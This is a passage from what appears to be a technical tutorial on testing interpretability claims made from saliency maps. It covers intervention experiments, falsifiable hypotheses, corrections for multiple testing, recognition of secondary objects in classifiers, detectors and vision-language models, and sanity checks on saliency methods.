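The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's rewards to different degrees, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between changes in saliency and changes in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27. The saliency map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score display, but it gave almost no indication of which changes to the score would reduce the agent's rewards most.

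The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed this pattern, with a correlation of $-0.275$ between distance and saliency. Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer to and further from the player. For the same enemy, the correlation weakened to $-0.028$, and none of the five showed a detectable effect. Something else that varied during play had probably produced the original correlation.

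Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. Their experiments support this for the maps they tested, but the results come from one trained agent per game. The tunnel and enemy experiments also measured saliency rather than behaviour, so they show that the maps were poor evidence for the claims, but not whether the agents aim at tunnels or avoid nearby enemies. Testing that would require recording where an agent sends the ball or which way it runs.

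Their classification of interventions also applies to photographs. A distortion changes pixels in a way that has no meaning in the scene, such as covering part of it with a grey square. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the scene but keeps the concept of interest, such as moving the spoon to the other side of the plate. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes something else that matters. For example, hiding a spoon full of chocolate sauce also hides some of the sauce.

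### From a vague claim to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition, partly because a striking picture makes people feel that they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. They don't want researchers to give up intuition. A map may suggest a hypothesis, and a different method can then test it. Their example is the role of neurons that respond to one feature, and they strengthen a claim about such neurons in four steps. The same steps work for the spoon:

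| Strength | Hypothesis | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Spoons are fundamental to how the network recognises chocolate sauce. | No experiment could contradict it. |
| Weak | If spoons matter, some saliency maps will highlight spoons. | Some maps would do so anyway, and there is no baseline. |
| Average | If the network uses the spoon, hiding it will lower the chocolate sauce logit. | Hiding almost anything might lower the logit. |
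| Strong | Hiding the spoon will lower the logit more than hiding an equal area elsewhere. If the network uses only the sauce on the spoon, hiding a clean spoon will not. | It still covers only one network and one kind of edit. |

The strong version is better than the others mainly because it includes a rival explanation that predicts a different result. A positive result then counts against the rival as well as for the hypothesis.

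*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up Leavitt and Morcos's argument and says that a falsifiable claim about a fault needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure. "Spoon" is a stable unit only if the researcher decides beforehand whether a ladle or a handle sticking out of a jar counts as one.

The claim also has to name the intervention. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a model built on the wiring diagram of the fly's visual system, found that the size of attribution effects depended on the intervention they were matched to. It recommends that claims state the model family, the intervention and the particular trained network they hold for. In the spoon example, describing the intervention includes saying what fill replaces the spoon.

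### Guesses selected from many

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a very large number of points in the scan without correcting for that number, so some passed the test by chance.

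A search through saliency maps carries the same risk. Suppose a team looks at maps for a class, lists 20 features that might be spurious and tests each at the 5% level. If none of the 20 has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one positive result is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The risk grows when software does the searching. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that tests hypotheses about a classifier by generating and editing images. One of its tools describes images without access to the current hypotheses, which helps keep them from biasing the descriptions. But a system that can test hundreds of hypotheses in a day will still produce many false positives unless it corrects for the number of tests.

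The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to reach $p\le0.0025$. A less strict alternative limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

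and accepts the first $k$ hypotheses. With $m=20$ and $q=0.05$, a single finding would still need $p\le0.0025$, but five findings could stand together if the largest of their p-values were at most 0.0125. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, apply this idea to model explanations by testing whether the output changes when uninformative substitutes replace a feature. One of their two procedures provably controls the false discovery rate but isn't yet feasible for large applications, and the other is approximate.

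These corrections only work if the researcher counts every hypothesis, including those abandoned as unpromising. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) discusses the opposite practice, HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). A researcher finds a pattern, builds a hypothesis around it and reports both as though the hypothesis had come first. This makes the result look more certain than it is, even if the researcher did not mean to mislead.

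The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the researcher publishes a dated hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) explains that this separates confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses specified in advance, from exploratory research, which generates them. Preregistration also removes much of the researcher's freedom to choose exclusion rules, outcomes and stopping points that favour the hypothesis.

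Interpretability researchers have begun to preregister their predictions. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the internal features of the language model Gemma, fixed its analysis before anyone inspected the measurements. It also fixed a threshold for the smallest effect that would matter, and a rule for judging each prediction by where its confidence interval fell relative to that threshold. The study reported that the result was the reverse of the prediction. Preregistration doesn't make a bad measure good, however. If Fong and Vedaldi had preregistered the animal test, it would still have compared mask values.

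Researchers can still browse saliency maps for ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because that work is meant to generate hypotheses. The requirements apply once someone presents a hypothesis as a finding.

### A protocol for testing a hypothesis from a map

The following protocol combines these recommendations for a hypothesis that a classifier relies on some feature of an image.

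1. Write down the prediction. Name the network, the class, the score (logit or probability), the edit and its fill, the smallest effect that would matter, and the result that would count against the hypothesis.
2. Collect fresh images. Exclude every image that helped to suggest the hypothesis, and choose the new ones by a rule that doesn't involve their saliency maps.
3. In each image, mark the feature and a control region with the same area, and if possible the same shape, amount of detail and distance from the centre.
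4. Hide the feature in one copy of the image and the control region in another. Record how far each edit lowers the score, and take the difference.
5. Insert the feature into images that lack it, and insert a control object of the same size into copies of them.
6. Correct for the number of hypotheses, including those that failed.
7. Report the average difference with a confidence interval, and repeat the test with a second fill.

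The test needs new images because a hypothesis nearly always fits the images that suggested it. Choosing the new images by their saliency maps would reintroduce this problem. A test that used only photographs in which the map highlights the spoon could show at most that the maps are right when they mark spoons, not how much the network relies on spoons in general.

The control region is needed because any damage to an image may lower the score. *AnswerMap* (2026) uses such a control with current vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It divides the image into 64 cells and covers the eight that a saliency map ranks highest with grey. On questions about text in photographs that the model Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, this changed 53.4% of the answers, compared with 8.2% when eight random cells were covered. Blur gave similar figures, 54.0% and 8.7%. Three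 other models gave similar results with grey.

That control matches the area of the map's region but not its content. The region presumably contains the text in question, whereas a random region is often wall or sky, and removing those rarely changes an answer about text. Covering some other text in the same photograph would be a stricter control. The spoon test has the same problem, because blurring removes much more detail from a shiny spoon with sharp edges than from a smooth tablecloth. Blurring a fork or the rim of a plate would be a better control.

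For a claim about one photograph, the control can be a set of random regions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test against $B$ random alternatives cannot give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$. With 20 control regions the same shape as the spoon, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, and the test gives that value only if hiding the spoon lowers the score more than hiding any control region does.

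### The spoon test with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team predicts that blurring the spoon will lower the "chocolate sauce" logit by at least 0.5 more than blurring a control region of equal area. It collects 100 new photographs of chocolate sauce that include a spoon. On average, blurring the spoon lowers the logit by 1.8, and blurring the control region lowers it by 0.4.

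Each photograph supplies both measurements, so the team subtracts one from the other within each photograph. The differences have an average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 3.0. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=1.4\pm1.98\times\frac{3.0}{\sqrt{100}}$$

or about 0.8 to 2.0. The whole interval lies above 0.5, so the prediction holds. With ten photographs and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would have run from about $-0.7$ to 3.5, and the team could not have ruled out that the spoon made no difference.

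If the spoon hypothesis was one of 20, Bonferroni's correction widens the interval to about 0.47 to 2.33. The team can still conclude that the spoon matters more than the control region, but no longer that the difference is at least 0.5. The same data support different conclusions depending on the number of hypotheses, so it is important to count them honestly.

The result supports a claim only about the average, because individual photographs differ a great deal, with a standard deviation of 3.0. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, blurring the control region lowers the logit more than blurring the spoon does in about a third of the photographs. The spoon may have little or no effect on the logit in many photographs and a large effect in others. A good next hypothesis would be that the effect is larger when the jar is out of view, but testing it properly would require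 comparing photographs with and without a visible jar in another fresh set.

The result also doesn't mean that the spoon is necessary for the classification. Suppose the network initially gives "chocolate sauce" a softmax probability of 0.95 and the other logits stay the same. Lowering the logit by 1.8 reduces the probability to 0.76, and lowering it by 0.4 reduces it to 0.93, so the prediction is still "chocolate sauce" in both cases. If blurring the spoon lowered every class's logit by 1.8, the probabilities would not change, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The team should therefore report the probability alongside the logit.

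The network may respond to the sauce on the spoon, to the shine of metal or to any piece of cutlery. Testing it on clean spoons, wooden spoons and forks would help to separate these explanations. The result also applies only to this trained network. Leavitt and Morcos make a related point about removing neurons, which tests a network that learned with those neurons present and so can't show whether it had to learn that way. Similarly, a network trained without images of spoons might recognise chocolate sauce just as well.

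For the insertion test, the team might add spoons to photographs of ice cream without sauce, and forks of the same size to copies of the same photographs. If the spoons raised the "chocolate sauce" logit more than the forks did, that would be evidence that the network treats a spoon as a sign of the sauce, as the Fisher vector classifier treated the source tag as a sign of a horse. If the logit didn't rise, a spoon might raise it only when sauce is also present, as in the toy classifier that took the smaller of its two numbers.

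The opposite can also happen. The toy classifier took the larger of hull and water, so a team that only hid features would have rejected a correct hypothesis about the water. Adding water to a photograph without a ship would have revealed the mistake.

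## Testing whether a model recognises secondary objects

A photograph of a dog may also contain a ball. If a classifier outputs "dog", that doesn't show whether it also recognised the ball. The dog is the primary object, meaning the one that the image's label names or that dominates the picture. The ball is a secondary object, which is any other object from one of the model's classes. A classifier computes a score for every class, so researchers can inspect the score for "ball" even when "dog" scores highest. But the "ball" score may be low even though the network recognises the ball, or high only because balls often appear with dogs.

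### What single-label accuracy hides

ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of each class and then asked people whether each picture contained an object of that class. These people didn't know the other classes and were told to ignore other objects. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) had new annotators identify every object in 10,000 of the validation images. They found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 of them. In 650 of these (30%), most annotators chose a different main object from the one in the label.

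Later counts are higher. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, a re-annotation published in 2026, reports several labels for 33.3% of images, compared with 21.6% in the labels from Tsipras and colleagues and 14.9% in those that Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected for *Are we done with ImageNet?* Some images in these counts have no secondary object, because a single object can have more than one valid label.

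Both 2020 studies used classifiers to propose the labels that people then checked, which may explain part of the difference. Beyer and colleagues also kept the original label without a human check when all the models agreed with it. Objects that none of the models scored highly could therefore go unrecorded, and these matter most for finding out what models miss.

Classifiers chose the ImageNet label about 10 percentage points less often on images with several objects. When Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the image, the gap almost disappeared, so many of the apparent errors were correct names for something else in the picture. This measure doesn't test whether a model recognises secondary objects, because a model that recognised exactly one object in every image would score 100%.

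A model's second and third choices are more informative than its first about whether it recognises secondary objects. Beyer and colleagues found that these later choices were much less accurate than the first but far better than chance, even though the models had learned from one label per image. But a correct second choice doesn't prove that the model recognised the object itself. Among images of desktop computers, 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard, so a model could guess "keyboard" from the monitor alone.

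The order of the choices also reflects labelling habits. On images labelled "desktop computer", a model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the ImageNet label 29.9% of the time. Two strong models matched it 71.1% of the time, so they had evidently learned which visible object tends to be the ImageNet label. Tsipras and colleagues describe a similar case with the pickelhaube, a spiked helmet. Annotators often considered the military uniform the main object, but models still predicted "pickelhaube". A secondary class can therefore rank below the primary one because of how people labelled the training set, even if the network recognises both objects equally well.

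### Competition between the dog and the ball

Suppose the logits for the photograph on the lawn are 8 for "dog" and 6 for "ball", and the exponentials of all the other logits add up to $e^4$. The softmax probability of "ball" is then

$$P_{\text{ball}}=\frac{e^6}{e^8+e^6+e^4}\approx0.117$$

Now suppose that removing the dog lowers its logit to 2 and changes nothing else:

$$P_{\text{ball}}=\frac{e^6}{e^2+e^6+e^4}\approx0.867$$

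The ball's probability has risen more than sevenfold, but its logit is still 6, so the network's response to the ball hasn't changed. The probability rose only because competing logits fell. Someone testing with probabilities alone could wrongly conclude that the network recognised the ball only after the dog was gone.

The ball's logit can also be misleading, because an edit can lower every logit equally, as in the spoon test. The ball's logit then falls although its probability doesn't change. Subtracting the average logit over all classes from each logit removes this shared change.

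The rank of a class also avoids the problem, but it depends on how finely the dataset divides the primary object. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, so a photograph of a terrier can push "ball" out of the top twenty even when the logit for "ball" is unusually high. A better reference is the logit that "ball" gets in similar photographs without a ball. If that logit averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a logit of 6 is exceptional, whatever the rank of "ball".

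The choice of score also affects the saliency map. The gradient of a class's probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x}=P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_kP_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

so it includes the gradients of all the rival classes. Suppose one pixel on the ball affects only the ball's logit and one pixel on the dog affects only the dog's logit, each with a gradient of 1. In a map for the ball's logit, the ball pixel gets 1 and the dog pixel gets 0. In a map for the ball's probability, they get about 0.104 and $-0.102$. If the map shows absolute values, as the original gradient method does, the dog appears almost as bright as the ball. A map for a secondary class should therefore start from the logit.

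### Four versions of one photograph

Researchers can test whether the network recognised the ball by comparing four versions of the photograph: the original, one without the dog, one without the ball, and one with neither. A high logit for the ball doesn't prove that the network recognised it, and nor does a map centred on it. If there are several balls, researchers have to remove them all, because one may be enough to keep the logit high. The usual rules for interventions apply, including the need for a control edit of the same size.

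There are four main outcomes. The table gives invented logits for "ball" in each version. The logit for "dog" is 8 in the original, and the logit for "ball" is typically 2 in a photograph without a ball. Inference from context has two rows because the lawn and the dog produce different patterns.

| Outcome | Original | Dog removed | Ball removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 7.8 | 7.8 | 2 | 2 |
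| Recognised but outscored | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Inferred from context (lawn) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Inferred from context (dog) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Not recognised | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two outcomes differ only in whether the class scores high enough in the original photograph, so the researcher has to set a threshold in advance. If the threshold is a probability of 0.2, a logit of 7.8 for "ball" gives a probability of about 0.45 and passes. A logit of 6 gives 0.117 and fails, although removing the ball lowers the logit sharply in both cases.

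Some patterns don't fit the table. For example, the logit may be 6 with both the ball and the dog, 6 with either one alone, and 2 with neither. This network does respond to the ball, because removing it once the dog is gone lowers the logit from 6 to 2. But removing only the ball has no effect, which looks like inference from context. The test therefore needs the version with neither object. The toy classifier that took the larger of hull and water raised the same difficulty.

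The dog can also lower the ball's logit itself, for example from 6 to 3, which is different from outscoring the ball in the softmax. The network may have learned to treat fur or paws as evidence against "ball", in which case it would recognise a ball on an empty lawn but miss the same ball next to a dog.

If all four logits are 6, the lawn alone is enough to produce that value, but the network might still recognise a ball elsewhere. The next step is to paste the ball into a scene where balls are rare, such as an office desk, and a control object of the same size into a second copy of that scene. If the ball raises the "ball" logit more than the control object does, that is evidence that the network recognises the ball without its usual context. A small rise is harder to interpret, because the wrong lighting or sharp edges around the pasted ball may have hindered recognition.

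### Sunglasses that GoogLeNet rarely named

Saliency maps can be sensible even for a class that the model rarely predicts correctly. Fong and Vedaldi computed deletion masks for the 50 ImageNet validation photographs labelled "sunglasses". GoogLeNet ranked the class first in only four of them, and this 8% accuracy was its second-lowest for any class. But the masks covered glasses in most of the photographs, and they concluded that the network had a reasonable concept of sunglasses.

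They then computed a second set of masks that lowered the probabilities of the five highest-scoring classes together, to show what had distracted the network. Comparing the two sets is a good way to look for an object that the network recognises but scores below another class. However, the second set also used a penalty on mask size ten times as large and a different smoothness setting, which may account for some of the differences between the masks.

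In 15 of the 46 misclassified photographs, the network gave "sunglasses" a softmax probability above 0.1, with a maximum of 0.441, which suggests that it often came close to the correct answer. Beyer and colleagues offer a possible reason for the errors. ImageNet also has a class called "sunglass", which they list as indistinguishable from "sunglasses". A network that divides its probability between duplicate classes can recognise the object every time and still choose the wrong class in most photographs. The published figures don't include the predicted class, so it isn't clear how many of the errors happened this way.

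In 30 of the 50 photographs, however, the probability of "sunglasses" was below 0.05, and in 13 it was 0.004 or less. Masks for these photographs are much less informative. With the default settings, the deletion game's formula applies a penalty of 0.0001 for each cell removed, and the most that removing cells can gain is the entire probability of the class. At a probability of 0.003, the penalty for removing more than 30 of the 784 cells always exceeds the gain, even if the glasses cover more cells than that. At 0.0003, the limit is three cells.

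The central disc from which each search starts may also matter more in these cases. Fong and Vedaldi choose the smallest disc that produces 99% of the drop in probability caused by blurring the whole image. If the original probability is already about as low as the probability for the fully blurred image, there is almost no drop to measure. A mask near the centre of a portrait may then cover the glasses mainly because the search started there.

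Fong and Vedaldi prefer deletion to preservation for difficult images because, they say, there is always some positive evidence for a class to delete. If so, even a class that is absent from the image will get a mask, which may look reasonable. Useful controls would be to compute masks for an absent class, such as "necklace", on the same photographs, and "sunglasses" masks on photographs of people with bare faces. If the sunglasses masks cover the eyes, the network may be responding to the place where glasses usually sit.

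The model may respond clearly to the glasses even if it gives "sunglasses" a low probability. If blurring the glasses lowers the probability from 0.003 to 0.0003, the absolute change is tiny, but the odds of "sunglasses" have fallen by a factor of ten. If the other logits stay the same, the "sunglasses" logit has dropped by 2.3. A much stronger test than looking at the masks would be to blur the glasses and a control region separately in all 50 photographs and compare the changes in that logit.

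### Maps for several objects in one image

The pointing game tests whether a saliency method can find a particular object among others. A method scores a hit if the highest point of its map for a class lies on an object of that class. Fong and Vedaldi compared methods on about 20,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with the objects outlined. They called an image difficult if the chosen class covered less than a quarter of it and at least one other class was present.

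| Method | Hits on all images | Hits on difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.93% | 17.86% |
| Gradient | 36.40% | 28.21% |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10% | 30.59% |
| Deletion mask | 37.49% | 30.64% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 41.78% | 32.73% |
| Occlusion with blurred circles | 45.41% | 37.45% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 50.95% | 41.99% |

Excitation backpropagation passes a signal for the chosen class backwards through the network. The contrastive version subtracts a second signal, which is meant to cancel whatever the class shares with others. This one change raised the score on difficult images by more than nine points, so a large part of the ordinary map apparently reflected shared features. When an image contains several objects, an ordinary map can easily highlight the wrong one.

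Even the best method missed on most of the difficult images. These scores don't measure how often the network failed to recognise the object, because a miss has several possible causes. The saliency method may be poor, the network may infer the object from its surroundings, or the network may not respond to the object at all. A hit on a single image is also weak evidence, because pointing at the centre of the image succeeds in more than one in six difficult images.

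SEAMS gave a clear result on a photograph of an ice-cream sundae. ViT-S/16, the small vision transformer from the SEAMS experiments, gave the photograph a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS once for each class, with the same settings. The "ice cream" mask covered the white scoop at the bottom of the glass, and the "chocolate sauce" mask covered the brown drizzle over the top. A third mask, made to preserve the network's summary of the entire image, covered both.

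The two logits differ by only $\ln(0.47/0.44)\approx0.07$, but single-label accuracy would count only one of the two answers. The separate masks are good evidence that the network's two answers depend on different parts of the photograph. In the earlier "chocolate sauce" photograph, by contrast, GoogLeNet relied more on the spoon than on the jar.

However, this is one chosen image, and it was unusually favourable because both classes already had a high probability. As with other SEAMS masks, the selected pixels are sufficient only together with the fill around them. To complete the test, one would need to remove the drizzle and check that the "chocolate sauce" logit falls while the "ice cream" logit stays the same.

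### Skis detected with the help of ski poles

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, so a secondary object doesn't have to outscore the primary one. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues developed D-RISE, a method for making saliency maps for single detections, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. D-RISE hides random parts of the image, usually 5,000 times, and each time looks for the new detection $d_j$ that is most similar to the target detection $d_t$:

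$$s(d_t,d_j)=\text{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

The first factor is the overlap between the boxes $L_t$ and $L_j$, computed as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. The second compares their class probabilities. The third, $O_j$, is the detector's estimate of how likely the new box is to contain any object, and D-RISE omits it for detectors that don't produce one. The saliency map is the sum of the masks, each weighted by its highest similarity. If detections of skis tend to persist when the ski poles are visible and weaken when the poles are hidden, the poles will be bright in the map.

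Petsiuk and colleagues found that, in one photograph, the tap above a sink helped the detector find the sink, although the tap lay outside the sink's box. The average saliency map for all detected sinks was also bright above the box. The annotators hadn't counted the tap as part of the sink, but taps appeared above sinks so often that the detector had learned to use them.

These maps show that context contributes to a detection, but they do not show that the detector would report skis where there are only poles. In one experiment, Petsiuk and colleagues tested for this kind of error using an artificial cue. They trained a detector, YOLOv3, on images in which a blue dot marked the top left corner of every box containing a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot to an empty part of the background, the detector could report a fire hydrant there, and the saliency map correctly marked the dot as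 the cause.

On ordinary images without dots, the detector's average precision for fire hydrants was about 11% lower in relative terms. It had evidently learned to recognise both hydrants and the dot, since it still found most hydrants without the dot. Judged from a single false detection, it would have seemed to rely on the dot alone.

D-RISE can also produce a saliency map for an object that the detector missed, because the target can be any box and class. In one photograph, the detector didn't report a backpack, but the backpack's map covered its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network still responds to the relevant features but loses the object at a later stage, for instance when it discards overlapping boxes. If so, the missed object is similar to one that a classifier recognises but scores below another object.

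Near-zero scores are a problem here too, because maps are usually rescaled for display, so even one built from very small similarities will have a bright area somewhere. A map of a missed object should therefore come with the similarity values and, for comparison, a map for a backpack at a place without one.

In the pointing game, 84.6% of D-RISE's highest points fell inside the object's outline, compared with 42.1% for Grad-CAM. These figures aren't comparable with the COCO results above because they cover only objects that the detector had found. D-RISE's similarity score also rewards overlap with the object's box, which probably helps put the map's highest point inside the object. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that any measure based on overlap with the object, including the pointing game, would penalise a faithful map of a detector that finds skis mainly by the poles.

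### What vision-language models leave out of a description

Many current vision-language models are available only through an interface that returns text, so researchers can't get a logit for a word such as "ball" or compute its gradient. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, test such models by removing objects from an image and measuring how much the description changes. They call this measure counterfactual semantic saliency.

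For each scene, they collect five descriptions of the original image and five of the image without an object $o$. A separate language model turns each description into a vector that represents its meaning. Scaled to length one, the vectors are $u_1,\dots,u_5$ for the original image and $v_1,\dots,v_5$ for the edited one, and the similarity of two descriptions is the product $u_j\cdot v_k$. The score is one minus the average similarity over all 25 pairs:

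$$\text{CSS}(o)=1-\frac{1}{25}\sum_{j,k}u_j\cdot v_k$$

The score is above zero even when removing an object makes no difference, because the model's wording varies each time it describes an image. If two sets of descriptions of the same unedited image have an average similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.1. The score is therefore more useful for comparing objects within a scene than as an absolute measure.

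The study covered 19 models and 307 scenes. An image generator removed three to six objects from each scene, one at a time, producing 1,306 edited images. People checked that the objects were gone. The researchers also collected over 16,000 descriptions from 227 participants, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene.

For each scene, Wen and colleagues compared the object whose removal changed a model's descriptions most with the one that mattered most to people. The models agreed with people in 57% to 65% of scenes, compared with 73% agreement between two groups of people and about 25% for an object chosen at random. The models depended more than people did on whether an object was large, central or high in contrast, and less on whether it was a person.

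Wen and colleagues identify the models' dependence on size as the main reason for the gap. Models that depended on size more strongly than people did tended to show lower agreement (a correlation of $-0.61$, $p=0.021$). But the study tested four attributes, and this result misses the $p\le0.0125$ threshold that a Bonferroni correction would require. Models from the same developer are also unlikely to be independent data points. The size explanation is plausible but needs confirmation on other models.

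In one scene, people's descriptions depended most on a fishing rod, but this was not true of any of the 19 models. Without the rod, people no longer described fishing equipment and instead saw a pile of rubbish. Many models still inferred that the scene was about fishing, and some described the rod as if it were still there. The models' descriptions changed more when a large white bird was removed.

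A small change in the description can therefore have at least three causes. The model may infer the missing object from its surroundings, it may have recognised the object without mentioning it, or it may never have recognised it. Wen and colleagues raise a similar problem with their finding about people. A model could seem insensitive to people because it describes people who are not in the image or because it rarely mentions people at all.

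Researchers could help separate these cases by asking the model whether the scene contains a fishing rod, before and after removing the rod. If the answer changes from yes to no, the model recognised the rod, even if its description didn't mention it. If the answer is yes both times, the model is inferring the rod from the rest of the scene or tends to answer yes to such questions. Asking about an object that was never there, such as an umbrella, would reveal that tendency. If the answer is no both times, the model probably missed the rod.

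Wen and colleagues also compared their scores with attention maps and two kinds of Grad-CAM map for one open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The maps and the scores tended to rank the objects differently, with average rank correlations between $-0.24$ and $-0.34$. But to get one map per scene, they took the highest value at each position over all the words in the description, which mixes the evidence for every object the model mentioned with the evidence for words like "the". A fairer test for a secondary object would use only the map for the word that names it, and compare that map with how much removing the object changes the word's probability.

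## Checking that a saliency map describes the model

An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline the hull of a ship without using a neural network. A saliency map that outlines the hull may therefore look like evidence about a classifier when it only describes the photograph. Researchers check for this by damaging the network to see whether the map changes, training networks for which they know the correct map, or editing the image in the order of importance that the map gives.

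### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones in steps, from the layer nearest the output to the one nearest the image, and recomputed the map for the same image after each step. A network with only random weights contains nothing from its training, so a map that stays the same can't be describing what the network learned.

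"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on test images. If a method gives the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't show what connects ships to the label "ship".

The networks were an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

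For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised many layers. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a similar outline surviving in maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Adebayo and colleagues also measured the rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels by importance. It stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values, but when they included the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

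The two results can differ this much because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. Suppose a handwritten digit covers a share $p$ of an image, all other pixels are zero, and two networks have completely unrelated gradients. Every empty pixel gets zero in both maps. Without signs, the rank correlation between the maps is then

$$\rho=\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p)+p^2}$$

which is 0.98 when the digit covers 20% of the image. With signs, it is about zero. The two networks have nothing in common, but their maps look alike because both contain the same digit.

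Convolutional layers can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single layer of 3 by 3 filters and ReLUs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern stays the same across a flat area and changes at an edge, so even random filters produce a map of edges.

Whether a method passes also depends on how the maps are compared. Grad-CAM maps changed about as little as guided backpropagation maps when measured by structural similarity, which compares the local patterns of two images. Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, and two blobs can get a high similarity score even when they lie over different objects.

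### Objections to the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. An ImageNet photograph usually has one object near the centre. An untrained network may already respond strongly to that object, and a trained network should rely on it, so even a correct method could give similar maps for both networks.

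They therefore built tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some handwritten digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they combined two photographs into one image, but only one photograph determined the label. That photograph came from a group of five classes that included "espresso", and the other came from a group that included "baboon". A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs. In the published examples, its guided backpropagation map covered only the espresso, whereas the map for an untrained network covered both photographs.

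The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned. That doesn't make the method useful for ordinary photographs. If the map of a ship looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, it isn't evidence that the trained one relies on the hull, whatever the reason for the resemblance. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to choose between methods, since both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed their version.

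*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) criticises randomising a model's weights from the top layer down. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers' responses to the image unchanged, so a map that draws on those responses should keep some of its structure. A large change in the map doesn't prove that a method is good either, because a method that returned random noise would always pass the test.

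Researchers still use the check on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising a vision transformer's weights changed its maps greatly, though the maps before and after were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. A report of this check should therefore name the similarity measure and state whether it ignores signs.

### Tests with a known answer

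A saliency map can depend on the learned weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Researchers test for this by building a task in which they know what the network has to use.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) evaluate saliency methods using questions about computer-generated scenes. They argue that an ordinary classifier detects the features of every class and separates the classes only at its last layer, so its maps for different classes may look alike even if the saliency method is sound. When a network answers questions, the question affects how it processes the image internally, so asking for the colour of the small cube should produce a different map from asking for the material of the sphere.

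CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 images, each with three to ten simple shapes on a plain grey surface. Its 39,761 simple questions each concern a single object, and its 100,000 complex questions can involve counting, comparison or position. Each question comes with masks of the relevant objects. Arras and colleagues trained one Relation Network on the original CLEVR dataset and used that model to compare ten saliency methods.

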